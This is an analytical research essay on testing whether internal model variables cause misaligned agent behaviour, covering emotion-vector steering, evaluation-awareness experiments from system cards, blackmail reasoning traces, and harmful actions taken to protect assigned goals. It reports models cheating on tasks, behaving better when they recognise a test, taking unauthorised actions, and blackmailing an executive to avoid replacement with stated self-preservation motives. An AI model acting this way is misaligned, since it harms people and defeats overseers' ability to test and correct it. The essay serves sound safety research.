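Apart from the refusals themselves, the main evidence for the negative judgement is that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all for negative, agitated emotions. The three closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the similarity is probably not due to chance, but it is small, accounting for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Vectors for similar emotions also tend to resemble each other, so these ten matches are much weaker evidence than ten independent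 ones would be.

If credential searches rise and then fall as the feature is strengthened, it is too simple to say that the feature promotes or prevents them. An experimenter who only weakened the feature would conclude that it promotes the searches, and one who only strengthened it would conclude that it prevents them. A developer who relied on either conclusion could cause more searches in a session where the feature started at a different level.

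Reporting only the difference between positive and negative steering can hide large effects. Anthropic reported the emotion experiments as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. If the unsteered rate is 60% and steering in either direction lowers it to 10%, that difference is zero. Plotting the rate at every steering strength, as Anthropic did for the credential search, would show both drops.

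A variable z could still govern the action if the action becomes more likely and then less likely as z increases, because f in p(s) = f(z(s)) can have any shape. The matching test would need to cover low, middle and high values of z. It would also need to count refusals separately from attempts to finish the task by ordinary means, because the frequency of credential searches would be similar at both extremes.

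### Changes during training

If a feature drives unwanted actions, changes in that feature during training might explain why such actions become more or less common. Anthropic looked for this by taking transcripts with misaligned actions, cutting them just before those actions, and having two versions of the model continue them. The base model had only learned to predict text, while the other version had been trained further to become an assistant. Cheating on tasks and exceeding the user's instructions increased most with this further training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly.

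The increases are harder to interpret than the decreases. The test used transcripts from the assistant version, chosen because it had misbehaved in them. This selection tends to raise the assistant's measured rate more than the base model's, so it could produce some of the increases but not the decreases. But the earlier part of a transcript may already contain subtle misbehaviour that the base model continues, which would raise its rate too.

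Anthropic could not trace the changes to particular features. If a feature's contribution to behaviour is its level z multiplied by its effect β, training changes the contribution by

β′z′ − βz,

where the primes mark the values after training. A researcher who assumes that β stays constant can predict the change from the level alone, as β(z′ − z). But the effects of individual features often changed during training, and there was no clear correlation between a feature's steering effect and the change in its level. Searching the training data for commands from the unwanted behaviour sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that had directly rewarded something very similar.

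Because of this, a variable validated in one version of a model, such as a direction that passed a histogram test, would need testing again in the next.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for every experiment on agents because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. The model may mention the test in its output, or its recognition may be detectable only in its activations.

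Anthropic tried to reduce this awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview by subtracting vectors during automated audits, in which another AI system sets up risky situations. The researchers built three vectors by contrasting prompts in which:

- an agent recognises that it is in a test, or doesn't
- someone monitors the agent's outputs, or nobody does
- an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching, or behaves consistently.

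The control vectors came from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the awareness vectors made the model mention testing less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

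Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives weaker support for a specific effect of awareness than the earlier experiment. The researchers used a similar method with five control vectors and 200 scenarios, and chose the scenarios partly because they often led the model to mention testing. They steered at a strength of 0.01 of a typical activation's length, compared with 0.1 in the earlier experiment.

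| Vector subtracted | Mentions of testing | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when unobserved | Clear fall | Clear rise |
| Being monitored | No significant fall | Rise |
| Being in a test rather than a conversation | No more change than with controls | No more change than with controls |
| Unrelated contrasts | No consistent change | Comparable to or smaller than the first vector |

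Some unrelated vectors apparently changed misaligned behaviour about as much as the most effective awareness vector did, so the clearest rise may be partly due to disturbing the model in general. The monitoring vector raised misaligned behaviour without significantly reducing mentions of testing, so its effect may not have come through awareness. The most effective vector also came from prompts about inconsistent behaviour, so removing it could affect the model's behaviour directly, regardless of what it represents about being tested.

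It is also unclear how to measure the variable. Anthropic compared three measures: probes, a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the transcript was a test, and a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. The measures had only small positive correlations with one another. They may detect different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable. A histogram test would need a separate run for each measure, since passing with one would be little evidence of passing with the others.

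A related experiment gives better evidence that an internal variable controls behaviour, though the behaviour is less serious. During training on coding tasks, Mythos 5 often represented the fact that a grader would score its work. When Anthropic subtracted vectors for this grader awareness in another version of the model, that version flagged minor decisions as judgement calls less often, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and declared less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell.

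The researchers then rewrote the training prompts to look more like ordinary use. The same habits became less common, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts also affect these habits. The behaviour changed more than the drop in awareness seems able to explain, which is evidence against a governing variable. The evidence would be stronger if the measure of awareness were more reliable.

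Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) described readouts of internal states in transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In some transcripts where the activations indicated that the model took the situation to be a test, it behaved well, but in others it took an unauthorised action anyway. The examples don't show how often awareness of a test accompanies either kind of conduct.

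Anthropic also found cases where the readouts suggested the model had settled on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it. Resampling from just before the reasoning starts could test this interpretation. If the reasoning makes no difference, the probability of the harmful action should already be close to 100% at that point. A probability of 60% would mean the reasoning, or chance events during it, could still change the outcome.

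In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected a readout of test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one, because the 43% depends on the judge, and only an intervention can show whether the model would have chosen differently without that awareness.

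*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line could affect many internal variables, so the result does not identify which one matters. A researcher with access to the activations could keep the line in the prompt and subtract an awareness vector. If cheating returned to about 34%, while subtracting control vectors left it near 7%, that would be good evidence that the line reduces cheating through the awareness vector.

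### Do stated motives explain blackmail?

In a widely used test of agents, a model learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and they sometimes write in their reasoning that they must survive. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences affect the decision in *Thought Branches*. They collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail from each of four models, then generated 100 continuations for each sentence. A language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

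Macar and colleagues extended the method in *Thought Anchors*, which replaces a sentence and measures the change in outcomes. Because a model may write the same idea again a few sentences later, they kept resampling whenever the idea reappeared, and compared the original outcomes only with continuations that didn't contain it at all. They also counted how many interventions it took to remove an idea permanently.

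Statements of self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four interventions. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, this equals a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as an email threatening to expose the affair, had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that statements about survival are more rationalisations than causes.

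The values are small enough to need explaining, because with 100 continuations on each side and two equally likely outcomes, sampling noise alone would give an average divergence of about 0.01. Either the estimates pool continuations from many sentences, or one outcome was already much more likely when these sentences appeared. In the second case, hardly any sentence at that point could have changed the decision, so the low score would partly reflect when the sentences appeared.

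The experiment also tested the effect of written sentences, not of an internal motive. Deleting every statement about survival leaves the threat of replacement in the prompt, and the model's activations can still represent it. Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows how something can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning and resampled the rest. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A motive could bias many small steps in the same way, even if the model never states it.

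They also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on the final outcome. Sentences that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Yet handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones (64.7% vs. 67.4% of cases), so the model probably returned to its earlier plan later in many of the handwritten cases. Text edits can therefore mislead in the same way as unnatural activations, here by making a real influence look weak.

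### Harm in defence of an assigned goal

The choice between blackmail and being replaced is one example of a conflict in which an agent must either cause harm or give up its goal. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, presented many such conflicts to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the simplest version, the model answers with a single token that stands for either the harmful action or refusal. The harmful answer's score minus the refusal's score, d, is then the log-odds of choosing harm.

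The researchers then tried to predict d from two quantities, the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm. To measure importance, they repeatedly asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and fitted a number u to each goal so that

P(losing goal i is worse than losing goal j) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^{−(u_i − u_j)}).

They measured severity in the same way. The fitted rankings matched the direction of the model's preference for 99% of goal pairs and 98% of harm pairs. An additive combination of importance and severity explained over half the variation in d for conflicts left out of the fitting.

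Importance and severity therefore predict a good deal about the choice, but other variables may also influence it, since two conflicts with the same predicted d can still have quite different probabilities of harm. The two scales also come from the model's answers rather than its activations. A researcher could look for directions in the activations that track importance and severity, steer along them, and run a matching test on conflicts with the same values of both.

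The rate of harmful actions depends not only on the goal and the harm, but also on how the conflict is presented and the format of the model's response. Placing the conflict in a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, but the ranking of conflicts from least to most risky stayed largely the same. The model took harmful actions more often when it responded through a software tool instead of free text, and less often when it had to discover the relevant facts.

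In the agent tasks, many runs ended without either a harmful action or a refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

P(harm) = P(the run reaches a decision) × P(harm, given a decision).

A harmful-action rate of 5% could mean that the agent always reaches a decision and almost always refuses, or that it reaches one in only 10% of runs and then chooses harm half the time. In the tasks studied, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. A steering experiment should report both how often the agent reaches a decision and how often it then chooses harm, because a vector that makes the agent lose track of its task would reduce harmful actions without making it more likely to refuse.
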